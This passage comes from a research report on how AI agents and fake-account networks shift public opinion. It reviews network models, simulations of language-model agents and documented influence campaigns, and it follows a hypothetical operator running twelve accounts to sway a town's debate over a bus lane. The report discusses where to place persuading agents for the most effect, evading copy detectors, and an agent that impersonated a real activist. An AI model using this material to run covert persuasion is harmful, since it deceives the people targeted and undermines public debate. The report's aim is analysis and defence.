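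An experiment on people gives a rough idea of how many committed members it takes to overturn a convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) paid groups to coordinate on a shared convention and then had confederates push for a different one. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, there were ten groups of 20, and the convention was a linguistic norm. Minorities below 25% of the group failed to overturn the convention, and change was abrupt once they reached 25%.

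If the 25% threshold applied exactly to the regular commenters in the town's online group, the operator would need 14 accounts, two more than it has. It would need nearly 6,700 to reach a quarter of the whole adult population. But the experiment does not establish 25% as a constant, since the figure comes from ten groups whose participants earned money by matching one another, as in the tangram experiment. The *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* add that every group was fully connected, so the experiment does not show where in a network to place the committed members.

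### Placement in the network

In the averaging model with no stubborn agent, the final consensus is a weighted average of the starting stances, and a person's weight measures their long-run influence. An inserted agent therefore shifts the consensus more if it persuades someone with a larger weight. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, analyse networks with a small core that broadcasts to a large periphery and hardly listens to it. The core then has nearly all the long-run influence. Suppose the editor of the town's newsletter has a weight of 0.05. If an agent persuades her to move five points, the final consensus moves by 0.25 points. The agent would have to move about 1,050 ordinary residents by five points each to have the same effect.

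Placement matters less for a permanent stubborn agent under pure averaging. The agent eventually brings everyone to its view from any position where people can hear it, and a better position only makes this happen sooner. With anchoring, position also affects where opinions settle. Bos and Bosi also consider *homophily*, the tendency of people to listen to others like themselves. In their model, it slows the mixing of views between groups but doesn't change whether errors eventually die out.

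Threshold models can lead to the opposite recommendation. Suppose each of the twelve accounts has 100 followers and people need to see two accounts before they act. If no two accounts share a follower, 1,200 people see one account each and nobody acts. If the accounts are paired so that both accounts in a pair have the same 100 followers, 600 people see two accounts each and all of them act. In an averaging model, the two arrangements would have the same total effect in the first round.

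Which advice to follow depends on whether people respond more than proportionally to a second source. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) tested this in a nationwide field experiment, randomly exposing people to either one or two friends whom a company had encouraged to share a mobile data coupon. They found support for complex contagion, with signals from several friends reinforcing each other. The random assignment makes this unusually good evidence, but it may not carry over to persuasion, because a coupon has a cash value and friends can share it without making an argument.

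Clustering helps a behaviour spread when people act only after seeing two contacts act. If a person's friends know one another, two people who have acted are likely to have a third friend in common, who sees both. A link to a distant part of the network exposes someone there to only one contact who has acted, which isn't enough. However, this conclusion depends on the threshold being strict. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) shows that long links speed up the spread when people occasionally act after seeing only one contact act, because a single early adopter in a distant neighbourhood can then start a new cluster.

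### Agents as adopters

An agent can also take the role of a person deciding whether to adopt something. Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues, from the University of Zurich and Corvinus University of Budapest, published a study of this in *npj Complexity* on 6 November 2026. *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, describes the method. The researchers took data from two earlier experiments, in which 277 people had judged energy policies and 284 had decided whether to switch to a new messaging app. In both, participants saw what others had chosen. Five language models then did the same tasks, and they generally needed fewer examples of a choice than the human participants did before making it themselves.

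Feng and colleagues put these measured thresholds into a simulation on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers. Across 155,520 runs, adoption spread further as the share of artificial agents grew, and even a fairly small share made a difference. Granovetter's example shows how this can happen. In the group that has no one with threshold 1, replacing almost anyone with an easily led agent can fill the gap and restart the cascade.

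Such agents would help Dana's operator only if support for the bus lane happened to be spreading, and would help the shopkeepers just as much if their view were spreading instead. The cascade reaches people only if they give an agent's choice the same weight as a friend's, which the researchers did not test in a live community.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how likely an agent is to adopt a claim as more of its peers endorse it. The curve is S-shaped, with the first endorsements having little effect, the next few a large one, and further ones little again. Agents needed less endorsement when the claim was plausible or the source reliable. In populations of agents, claims spread further on clustered networks than on random ones, and a consensus was far harder to remove than to establish. This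 last result fits a threshold model, in which an agent whose neighbours mostly hold a view stays above its threshold even after whoever started the cascade has left. If agents were instead anchored to their initial views, the population would return to where it began. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured only agents, so their results can't show whether a human town would keep the consensus or return to its earlier views.

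### AI errors that return through training

The agent in the model by Bos and Bosi has no stance to promote. AI systems put slightly wrong information into a network, people pass it on, and the systems later retrain on what people are saying. The model follows *distortion*, the distance between beliefs and the truth. Its stability condition is easier to read with some new symbols. Let $h$ be the factor by which human sharing alone would multiply distortion in each round, after people have checked or forgotten some of it. Let $c$ be the share of distortion that survives this checking, $\mu$ the share of people's information that comes from AI, and $\kappa$ the share of AI distortion that a regulator filters out. Distortion dies away if

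$$(1-\mu)h+\mu c(1-\kappa)<1.$$

Bos and Bosi conclude that small AI errors can grow until collective knowledge collapses. They also conclude that a network that would be stable without AI needs more filtering as the amount of AI increases, but the condition contradicts this. Since some checking always takes place, $c$ is below 1, and if the network is stable without AI, $h$ is below 1 too. Without a filter, the left-hand side is a weighted average of these two numbers, so it stays below 1 for every value of $\mu$. The formula for the required filter does rise with $\mu$ in this region, but all its values are negative, which means that no filter is needed.

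Filtering matters only when $h$ is above 1, meaning that false rumours would grow even without AI. If $h=1.2$, $c=0.8$ and 30% of information comes from AI, the left-hand side is $0.84+0.24=1.08$, and a regulator has to filter out at least a third of the AI distortion. If 60% comes from AI, the left-hand side is 0.96 and no filter is necessary. More AI makes this network safer because it displaces the human sharing that was amplifying errors.

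AI could still do harm in the model if it led people to check less. In a later part of the paper, Bos and Bosi assume that people check less when AI content is more common or less accurate. Less checking raises both $h$ and $c$, and could push $h$ above 1. Whether that happens depends on human behaviour, which the model assumes rather than predicts. The equations are also an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so they can indicate when errors start to grow but not how large they would become.

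### Measured and assumed parameters

| Quantity | Measured on people | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on others, $\lambda$ | Estimates from experiments on social influence | The same fixed value for a whole town |
| Share of attention for the agent, $w$ | Only the product $\lambda w$, from persuasion experiments | 0.1 in the worked example |
| Confidence range, $\varepsilon$ | No measurement in Hegselmann's model | Values from 0.01 to 0.5 |
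| Adoption thresholds | Choices by 561 people about energy policy and a messaging app | That they apply to other choices and real networks |
| Extra effect of a second contact | Field experiment with a mobile data coupon | That political opinions spread in the same way |
| Critical mass of 25% | Ten groups paid to coordinate | That it holds without payment |
| Amplification, checking and retraining | None in Bos and Bosi's model | All values |

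For the bus lane, the most serious gap is the value of $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, doubling the agent's share of attention from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the final mean from 0.455 to 0.50. Keeping the share at 0.1 and raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the mean to 0.68. Hegselmann and Krause note that researchers have used the anchoring model with experiments to estimate how open people are to influence. But a person may hold on to their first opinion about parking outside their own shop much more firmly than their first opinion about a question they heard in a laboratory, so a value from one setting is a poor guide to the other.

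## Simulated networks made of language model agents

In a simulated population, a language model replaces the mathematical rule for how far one person's opinion shifts after hearing another person. Researchers then don't have to choose a value for $\lambda$, but their results depend on tendencies the model learned in training, which are harder to inspect than an equation.

### One round, step by step

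*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* simulated five networks of 18 to 42 agents. Each network copied the follow links among a small group of real Twitter users, with one agent in place of each user, and used no other information about them. Each run concerned one of 55 policy statements, for example that cities should ban private cars from their centres. The most-followed agent became the persuader and argued for the statement. In half the runs, a rival elsewhere in the network argued against it. The program fixed the persuader's stance at 1 and the rival's at 0, which made them stubborn agents.

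Every run lasted ten rounds, and each round had four steps:

1. The persuader reads its feed and acts, for example by posting or commenting.
2. The other agents read their feeds and act. A feed always includes posts by accounts the agent follows, and any other post has a 30% chance of appearing. The program ranks the posts by recency and reactions and keeps ten. All agents read the same frozen set of posts, so none can answer another's reply until the next round.
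3. The program asks every agent except the persuaders for its stance.
4. It logs the round, including who saw which post and how the post reached them.

The question in the third step has seven possible answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The program reads the probability $p_k$ that the model assigns to each answer $k$ and computes

$$b=\sum_{k=1}^{7}p_k\,\frac{k-1}{6}.$$

If the model puts 50% on "neutral", 30% on "lean to agree" and 20% on "somewhat agree", then $b=(0.5\times3+0.3\times4+0.2\times5)/6\approx0.62$. The formula reflects small shifts that a single answer would not show. But an agent split evenly between the two extremes scores 0.5, the same as an agent certain to answer "neutral".

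The program also uses the score to rewrite each agent's instructions, which then state its latest stance and no longer mention where it started. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, the program instead repeats the starting position at every step. The first design resembles the mathematical models based on pure averaging, and the second resembles those that anchor agents to their first opinion. In those models, that difference determined whether a persistent agent won over the whole town or shifted it by a few points.

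The researchers ran every combination of two set-ups, five networks, four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), 55 statements and two random seeds, for a total of 4,400 runs.

### One persuader and two rivals

Before the runs, the researchers measured each model's *prior*, the stance it reports on a statement when it has no persona, feed or network. A single persuader generally moved the agents' average stance away from the prior and towards its own, but with two rival persuaders the average ended much closer to the prior. Among GPT-4o agents, the share that ended up opposed to the statement rose from 4.5% with one persuader to 25.5% with two.

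A smaller test of 32 runs suggests that the content of the argument mattered more than the persuader's position in the network. The researchers kept the network and agents the same but reversed the statement the first persuader argued for. With two rivals, the average movement changed from +0.043 to −0.085 for GPT-4o and from +0.093 to −0.141 for GPT-4.1.

If someone simulates the bus lane with agents for both the operator and the shopkeepers, the result may therefore mostly reflect how the chosen model answers questions about bus lanes. The four models ranked the topics similarly, with climate and economic policy ending higher and cultural norms lower. Switching to another of these models might not change the winner, but the result would still reflect the models rather than the town.

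Competition between persuaders also seemed to make agents waver. With two persuaders, 58% of GPT-4o agents started neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with one. Part of this increase comes from the set-up, because the program assigned starting stances by how close each agent was to the persuaders in the network. With two persuaders, most agents began near neutral, while with one they began anywhere between neutral and strongly in favour. In the one-persuader runs, no agent was instructed to start out disagreeing, which also made the persuader's task easier than Dana Reed's.

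The most surprising result concerns network density, the share of possible links that exist, and the starting stances complicate this result too. One network had a density of 0.65, and the others ranged from 0.10 to 0.26. The table shows the share of agents whose stance rose by at least 0.10, with the range across the four models.

| | Densest network | Other four networks |
|---|---|---|
| One persuader | 22–52% | 69–83% |
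| Two rivals | 49–68% | 37–55% |

The researchers suggest that in a dense network, what other agents say drowns out a lone persuader, while with two rival persuaders the many links reinforce whichever side takes the lead. But in the densest network with one persuader, nearly all agents already agreed at the start, so many of their stances had little room to rise. This ceiling could explain much of the first row. It can't explain the second row, where stances started around 0.5, but a single dense network isn't enough to separate the effect of density from that of the network's other unusual features.

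### Direct and relayed messages

The researchers used the log to examine how much of the change in agents' stances came directly from the persuaders and how much came through other agents. For each agent and round, they counted the messages from persuaders and from other agents, and estimated how far the agent's stance moved with each additional message of either kind.

When a supporter and an opponent competed, their direct messages had small but consistent associations with movement in all four models. An agent saw roughly 50 direct messages from each side over ten rounds. Together, the supporter's messages were associated with a rise of 0.16 to 0.26, and the opponent's with a fall of 0.22 to 0.32. Opponent messages that other agents had passed on or reframed were associated with a further fall of 0.015 to 0.053. The corresponding association for the supporter's relayed messages was significant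 in only two of the four models.

The evidence for the relayed effect is weaker than for the direct one. The relayed effect was not statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for differences between networks and topics, but it was significant when they also adjusted for the agent's previous stance. Exposure was also not random, since an agent already moving towards the opponent may follow accounts that show it more of the opponent's messages. The relayed effect also differs from the spillover effect defined at the start of this report, because the agents who received relayed messages had usually seen many of the persuader's own posts too.

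With one persuader, agents changed their opinions a great deal, but those who saw more of its messages did not consistently change them more. A few messages may have been enough, or the agents may have drifted towards agreement for reasons unrelated to the persuader. The 4,400 runs can't distinguish between these explanations, because every run included at least one persuader.

Agents also rarely said that their views had changed. About 0.2% of their messages stated a reversal of view and 12% softened a position, but the probe detected much more movement. Someone who monitored such a network by reading the posts would miss most of these changes.

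### Drift towards agreement

*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to take unprompted drift seriously. The researchers had 140 agents discuss the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. They chose it because it has no scientifically correct answer that the models could be drawn towards. Each agent held one of seven positions. In each encounter, one agent argued for its position, and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. An agent that accepted the argument moved one step towards the speaker's position.

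The agents ended up agreeing with the statement whether it said that the ship is the same or that it is completely different, so the wording determined which side won. This happened with both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, whether the starting stances were evenly spread or divided between the two extremes. A researcher who simulated the bus lane debate only with the statement "the town should build the lane" could easily mistake this drift toward agreement for the success of Dana's posts.

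The exception was in populations where all 140 agents started out opposed, 101 of them strongly. Mistral agents still drifted to agreement, but Llama agents remained opposed, and with the "different" wording most of them stayed strongly opposed.

Cau and colleagues first interpreted the drift as agreeableness and *sycophancy*, going along with whatever the other party says. The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), rejects that explanation. Sycophantic agents would accept arguments from both sides equally often, but these agents were more likely to accept arguments that favoured the statement. The acceptance rates in the preprint fit the new interpretation well for Mistral, but Llama agents accepted nearly everything in the evenly spread population.

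The researchers also used a separate classifier for logical fallacies, which found many irrelevant premises and appeals to authority. In the evenly spread population, Llama agents changed their position after 72% to 75% of fallacious arguments, and Mistral agents after 45% to 49%. Cau and colleagues conclude that fallacies strongly influence the agents. This may be true, but the preprint doesn't give a comparable rate for sound arguments, and a Llama agent that accepts almost any argument will also accept most fallacious ones.

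In this first simulation, any agent could meet any other. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* repeats the debate on networks with different degrees of homophily. Agents converged more easily when they had more links to agents with the opposite view, but separate opinions could survive when agents were linked mostly to others like themselves. The pattern again depended on the model.

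### Four accounts against one at equal exposure

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) separates the effect of the number of accounts from that of the number of posts by holding constant how many posts each agent saw. On its simulated platform, 12 ordinary agents wrote short posts about platform policy and voted on one another's posts for six rounds. In each round from the second on, every agent saw four ordinary posts and one from an attacker, who used either a single account or four accounts in rotation. In both cases, the attacker got 60 views (12 agents × 5 rounds).

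The experiment used seven openly available models, four topics and four random seeds. With two further conditions that had no attacker, this made 448 runs. The researchers had fixed their analysis in advance. They measured how far the ordinary agents moved in the attacker's direction on a scale from −3 to 3:

| Models | Four accounts minus one | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four smaller models | +0.057 | −0.009 to 0.125 |
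| Three larger models | −0.040 | −0.113 to 0.035 |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and neither is distinguishable from zero. The intervals rule out an advantage for the four accounts of more than about two points on a scale of 0 to 100, so the result is reasonably informative about these agents in this arrangement.

However, Dana's operator would have several of the twelve accounts agree in the same feed, and this arrangement leaves that out. An agent saw only one of the attacker's posts per round, whereas people in the experiment by Song and colleagues faced several agreeing agents at once. Usman and Williamson therefore tested whether spreading an argument over several names helps, but not whether apparent consensus does.

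The effect of the feed was clearer. Agents that saw popular posts by other agents wrote posts with slightly more similar wording than agents that saw only the topic. This doesn't mean they agreed more, since people on opposite sides of an argument can both use the phrase "rush-hour delay".

### An instruction to manipulate

*To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) tested the effect of telling an agent to manipulate and persuade its partner. The test used 480 20-round debates about the causes of climate change, held between pairs of agents rather than in a network. One agent had no assigned view. The other had to argue that humans are the main cause, that natural processes are, or neither, and in half the debates it also received the instruction to manipulate. Each agent was either GPT-6 Luna or Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

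The instruction to "manipulate" had no reliable effect. On a scale from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes), the target's average shift was −0.50 without it and −0.32 with it ($p=0.27$). But this average is a poor test of persuasion, because a successful persuader would raise the target's score in some debates and lower it in others. The change in the gap between the two agents is more useful. The gap grew by 0.23 points without the instruction and shrank by 0.21 with it, a difference of 0.44 ($p=0.063$), or about seven points on a scale of 0 to 100. A fairly large effect therefore remains possible, but the results do suggest that the instruction adds less than an operator might hope when it names no particular tactic.

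A shrinking gap doesn't prove persuasion either, because the persuader may be the one whose opinion changes. Agents assigned to argue for natural causes moved further toward their partners (from 2.59 to 3.89 on average) than their partners moved toward them (from 5.33 to 4.81). *Belief Cascades* could not have detected this, because its program fixed the persuaders' stances and never measured them. Dana's operator may also need to fix the agent's stance, since an agent that argues with a shopkeeper for weeks might otherwise start to concede his points.

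Siahkamari and colleagues measured each agent's stance by asking it for a rating after every round and by keeping a running score that moved one step whenever the agent accepted or rejected an argument. The two measures matched only about a third of the time and differed by roughly 1.4 points on average. The targets accepted about 90% of the arguments they heard, yet their ratings often didn't change. Counting acceptances, as Cau and colleagues do, can therefore show much more opinion change than asking for ratings.

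### A campaign among simulated civilians

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole campaigns. Each main run had 10,000 ordinary agents, called civilians, and 1,000 operators' accounts, all using Gemma 4 31B. A manager agent that never posted gave the operators private guidance. The campaign went through ten phases, from studying the population to posting, amplifying and adapting. The researchers also completed a run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators to show that the system works at that size.

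The civilians wrote their own posts, but a formula changed their beliefs. When a civilian saw a relevant post, a language model acting as judge rated it, and the program then moved the civilian's belief, a number from 0 to 10, by

$$\Delta=p\,\tau\,u\,r\,\lambda\,d\,\gamma.$$

Here $p$ is the judged persuasiveness of the post, $\tau$ is the civilian's trust in its source, $u$ is a weight for that civilian, $r$ is a factor that shrinks when the same post appears again, $d$ is the direction of the argument, and $\gamma$ is the judge's confidence. The symbol $\lambda$ is a general rate of change, not the weight on others in the averaging models. With invented values of $p=0.6$, $\tau=0.5$, $\gamma=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.1$, and the other factors equal to 1, one post moves the civilian by 0.024. If the researcher sets $\lambda$ to 0.2, the same post moves the civilian twice as far.

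The size of the final effect therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices. They measured each campaign's effect by subtracting the change in a matched run without operators. One campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 and support for eating insects by 0.132, and another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three differences are highly significant across 13 pairs of runs, but this shows only that the program gives consistent results. Olejnik and colleagues state that the figures do not estimate real persuasion.

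The campaign against institutions had one target and the other campaign had two, and their content also differed, so comparing them doesn't show that destroying trust is easier than building it. The formula also has no term that pulls a civilian back towards an earlier belief, although most of the effect of a real conversation disappears within months. The campaigns had one operator's account for every ten civilians. At that ratio, the fictional town would have 2,000 such accounts, not twelve.

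The simulation is more useful for showing that the number of posts about a topic can be a poor measure of how much opinions change. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by almost the same amount, yet civilians wrote nearly three times as many posts about Russia as about eating insects. An analyst who judged the two efforts by post counts would have ranked them wrongly, at least in this simulation.

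### The same messages, read by people and by models

Whether these simulations predict what people do depends first on how well they reproduce the step they all repeat, in which an agent reads some messages and updates its stance. Breum and colleagues found that human raters and a simulated sceptic favoured different styles of argument. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) later made a more direct comparison in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* by matching each person with a simulated counterpart.

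In one study, 391 people in Britain rated their stance on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs from −2 to 2, before and after reading three comments from r/ChangeMyView on each topic. Six models then played the role of each participant. Each model received the person's starting stance, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, read the same comments and predicted the new stance.

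| Model | Average difference (person minus model) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average difference but not in the mean absolute error. If a model's prediction is a point too high for one person and a point too low for another, the average difference is 0 but the mean absolute error is 1. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference and the second-largest absolute error, so it was often wrong about individuals, but in both directions. Only Llama's average difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of models.

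On a scale of 0 to 100, the absolute errors are 16 to 23 points, more than the roughly 13 points by which the AI models moved people in the 2026 contests. One benchmark for these errors is a rule that always predicts no change. Its absolute error equals the average size of the human shifts, and the rule might be hard to beat because many participants kept their original stance.

Errors that cancel out may barely affect an estimate of a town's average opinion. They matter more when the outcome depends on particular people, as in Granovetter's example, where a single missing threshold stops the cascade. The models also shared some errors. Most predicted too many neutral stances and too few extreme ones. They changed their stances more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of how convincing the three comments were had almost no correlation with the participants' rankings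 (averages between −0.04 and 0.02). A simulation with this last fault could predict the average shift correctly and still not help anyone choose between two versions of Dana's post.

The wording of the statement also affected the results here, but in the opposite direction from the Ship of Theseus. Gemini agents lowered their support for a basic income by 0.54 points when the statement favoured it and by only 0.05 when the statement opposed it. Among people, the shifts were 0.43 and 0.36. Researchers therefore can't correct for the effect of wording by assuming that models always lean towards agreement.

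Accurate predictions required the person's real starting stance. When the models had to infer it from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six did so poorly, and their predictions of the final stance differed significantly from the human answers. Leaving out demographics and personality made no consistent difference when the real starting stance was provided. This is a problem for simulations that invent the starting stances, as *Belief Cascades* does by deriving them from network position.

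Model-generated stances are also a problem for simulations that begin with real ones, because every round after the first starts from the model's own output. Pohl and colleagues call this *simulation drift*. Suppose a model pulls every agent 5% closer to neutral in each round than people would move. After ten rounds, $0.95^{10}\approx60\%$ of each agent's distance from neutral remains. If neutral is 0.5, a simulated shopkeeper who started at 0.10 is now at 0.26, even though nothing said in the simulation would have softened a real shopkeeper's stance. Pohl and colleagues tested only one round, so the actual rate of drift is unknown.

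The comparison may even make the models look better than they are, because the comments were public and some of the models may have been trained on them, along with other users' reactions.

### Uses and validation

One advantage of simulations over field experiments is that they record every exposure to an argument. In a real forum, a researcher can rarely tell who heard an argument from whom. Simulations also avoid harming people. In a simulation, the Zurich team's invented identities would have deceived only other agents.

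Usman and Williamson argue that simulations should be used to rule out or qualify supposed threats before running costly or risky studies on people. But a null result among agents is no better evidence about people than a positive one. If crowds sway people but not agents, researchers who rely on a simulation will dismiss a real danger. A more modest use is to improve the design of the human experiment. Their own test shows that a study of several accounts has to hold the number of views constant, and a researcher could learn that from agents before paying any participants.

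Researchers don't need to validate a simulation against people when their question is about agents, but the results still hold only for the models and instructions they tested.

Some checks are easy to add when a simulation is used to support claims about people. Every simulation of persuasion should include runs without a persuader and runs with the statement reversed, and should use several models. Researchers should also have people check how the program measures stance. In an early stage of their project, Usman and Williamson had two language models label the stances in agents' posts. The models' labels matched only 44% of the time and showed the treatment working in opposite directions.

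A harder test would compare people and agents over several rounds in the same network. For the bus lane, researchers could survey a few hundred residents, give each simulated resident a starting stance from the survey, and publish the simulation's predictions before anyone posts an argument. They could then bring the residents together in online groups, with their consent, and give some groups Dana's post from one account and others the same arguments from three. The simulation would pass if it predicted the difference between the groups, including the change among residents who had not seen the post. None of these simulations has been tested this way yet.

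## Influence campaigns run with agents

Dana Reed's operator uses twelve accounts to try to persuade one town. Governments and commercial firms run hundreds or thousands of fake accounts, and many now use language models to write the posts. Schroeder and colleagues argue in a January 2026 *Science* article on AI swarms that agents could make such networks far more effective as well as cheaper.

### The swarm argument

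Schroeder and colleagues compare agent-run campaigns with the Twitter operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran with human staff in 2016. Eady and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this partly as an example of the limits of human labour. Employees cost money, and they can post only so often and try only so many versions of a message. But the agency also wanted to spread doubt and distrust, so the operation may not have failed by the agency's own standards.

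Language model agents are expected to extend what influence campaigns can do in five ways. One operator could run thousands of personas that adjust to one another as events unfold. The agents could map a social network to find the communities most open to a message. They could vary their writing and posting times enough to evade detectors that look for copies. They could try many versions of a post and spread the ones that do best. They could also stay in a community long after an ordinary campaign would have ended.

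Together, these abilities would let an operator make a view appear widely shared in many communities at once. Members who were deceived would repeat the view, which could then reach people no agent had contacted. Schroeder and colleagues describe their statements about these harms as "conditional claims", because the harms depend on how platforms rank posts, sell advertising and moderate content.

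| Step in the argument | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Models write persuasive text | Experiments on tens of thousands of people |
| One operator runs about a thousand personas | Documented campaigns |
| Varied writing hides the network | Partial: text classifiers failed on a 2023 botnet, but its coordination gave it away |
| Agents learn which posts persuade | Forecast |
| Agents stay in a community for years | Forecast |
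| Apparent consensus changes opinions | Small experiments on people who knew they faced AI |
| The change spreads to people no agent reached | Forecast, with some support from models and simulations |

There is reason to doubt the forecast that agents will learn to write more persuasive posts. To reliably detect a difference of one percentage point in the share of readers that two versions of a post win over, an operator would need about 39,000 readers for each version and would have to know what all of them thought afterwards. Agents on social platforms mostly see likes, replies and shares. An agent that keeps whatever gets the most likes will probably get better at attracting likes, which may have little to do with changing minds. If hardly anyone reacts to its posts, the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

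If the 1% of users who saw most of the Russian content in 2016 had chosen to follow accounts of that kind, faster and cheaper writing would mainly have given them more to read. To have a wider effect, agents would have to reach the other 99%, which depends on followers and ranking software at least as much as on the text.

### Campaigns up to the autumn of 2026

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, summarises an early case that Yang and Menczer analysed in 2023. More than a thousand fake Twitter accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, and replied to and retweeted one another. They promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites and spread harmful comments, so the network looks more like a scam than a political campaign. The study covered the accounts and how to detect them, but not whether any reader changed an opinion.

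Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. The documents suggest that the company was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Internal documents like these are better evidence of what a company intended than of what it achieved.

Campaigns closer to the swarm Schroeder and colleagues describe came to light in September 2026. The Jerusalem Post summarises an investigation by *The New York Times* into state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private firms in Israel. Together, they ran thousands of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, using Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. According to American officials, this was one of the first times agents built on such models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating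 the message.

The most detailed figures concern IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said that it bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to raise engagement and, according to Sellek, were not very successful. He denies that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and describes the project as defensive research. The accounts published content both for and against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, which is consistent with a test but also with an attempt to inflame an argument. Posts on opposite sides would tend to cancel out in the average stance. Sellek has an obvious reason to play down the effect, and weak engagement doesn't show whether opinions changed.

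A few weeks earlier, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had called AI-generated content a nearly standard part of many of the threats the company tracks, including influence operations. But Meta had not yet seen hostile groups use agents extensively at scale. It thinks its defences still hold these groups back because detection is based on how accounts behave, not on how convincing their text is. The newspaper's findings are compatible with this, since a handful of groups can run campaigns with agents while most operators still use models only to write.

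### Reach in the developers' reports

AI developers see a campaign while somebody is still preparing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by users of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. The scale measures how far content spread, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone believed it.

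| Campaign | Accounts or outlets | Observed reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Fake accounts and local influencers | None beyond the network | 1 |
| French advertising agency, targets on six continents | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching accounts, over 250 commenting accounts | Little engagement with most of at least 8,913 articles | 2 |
| Commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 accounts, one fake news site | No evidence of spread to real communities | 2 |
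| Fabricated news in Bangladesh | Several channels and profiles on three platforms | No evidence of a wider audience | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 accounts | Several platforms, public attention unconfirmed | 3 |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Paid promotion on over 100 channels | Shared by sympathetic channels | 3 |
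| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | A radio station and Telegram channels | Daily broadcasts, repeated by local news outlets | 4 |

Most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement. The widest real audiences came through state media, where Claude supplied text to broadcasters that already had audiences through established channels such as radio and global television. Even among the state media posts that Anthropic could match to Claude's output, one on Telegram had only about 2,000 views.

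The low engagement does not necessarily mean that the campaigns would have failed. Anthropic closed several before they had time to build an audience, and it sees only the people who use its own models. But it chose these cases as the most notable it had found, so the typical campaign probably did no better.

In most of these cases, people decided what to publish and used Claude to write or edit it, rather than leaving agents to run the campaign themselves. One campaign more closely resembled the conversations that researchers have tested. Anthropic links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. An agent impersonated a real activist in live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an agent. They may have trusted the agent because they trusted him, so experiments with anonymous partners could understate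 how persuasive such messages can be. Nobody recorded the contacts' views before or after the conversations.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that operators usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and seldom use only one platform. A developer may therefore see the drafts but few of the people who read the posts, and a platform can see those readers without seeing how the operator produced the posts. OpenAI has since described two more campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel.

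The number of accounts is a poor guide to reach. Meta found about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, but most were dormant, and Meta thinks their owners were storing them for later use. An Iran-linked network had only four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, posing as American activists, students and designers. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, according to the Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of Meta's findings. Some of those followers may have been fake, and a follower doesn't necessarily read the posts.

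Engagement figures can also be part of the deception, because firms that sell influence have good reason to show customers large numbers. The Malaysian platform's dashboards showed its operators millions of likes and views for one official's account, but the numbers came from the operators' own tools, and the platform could generate artificial views.

### Cheap text and scarce attention

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but she considers it still an open question whether the campaigns change public opinion.

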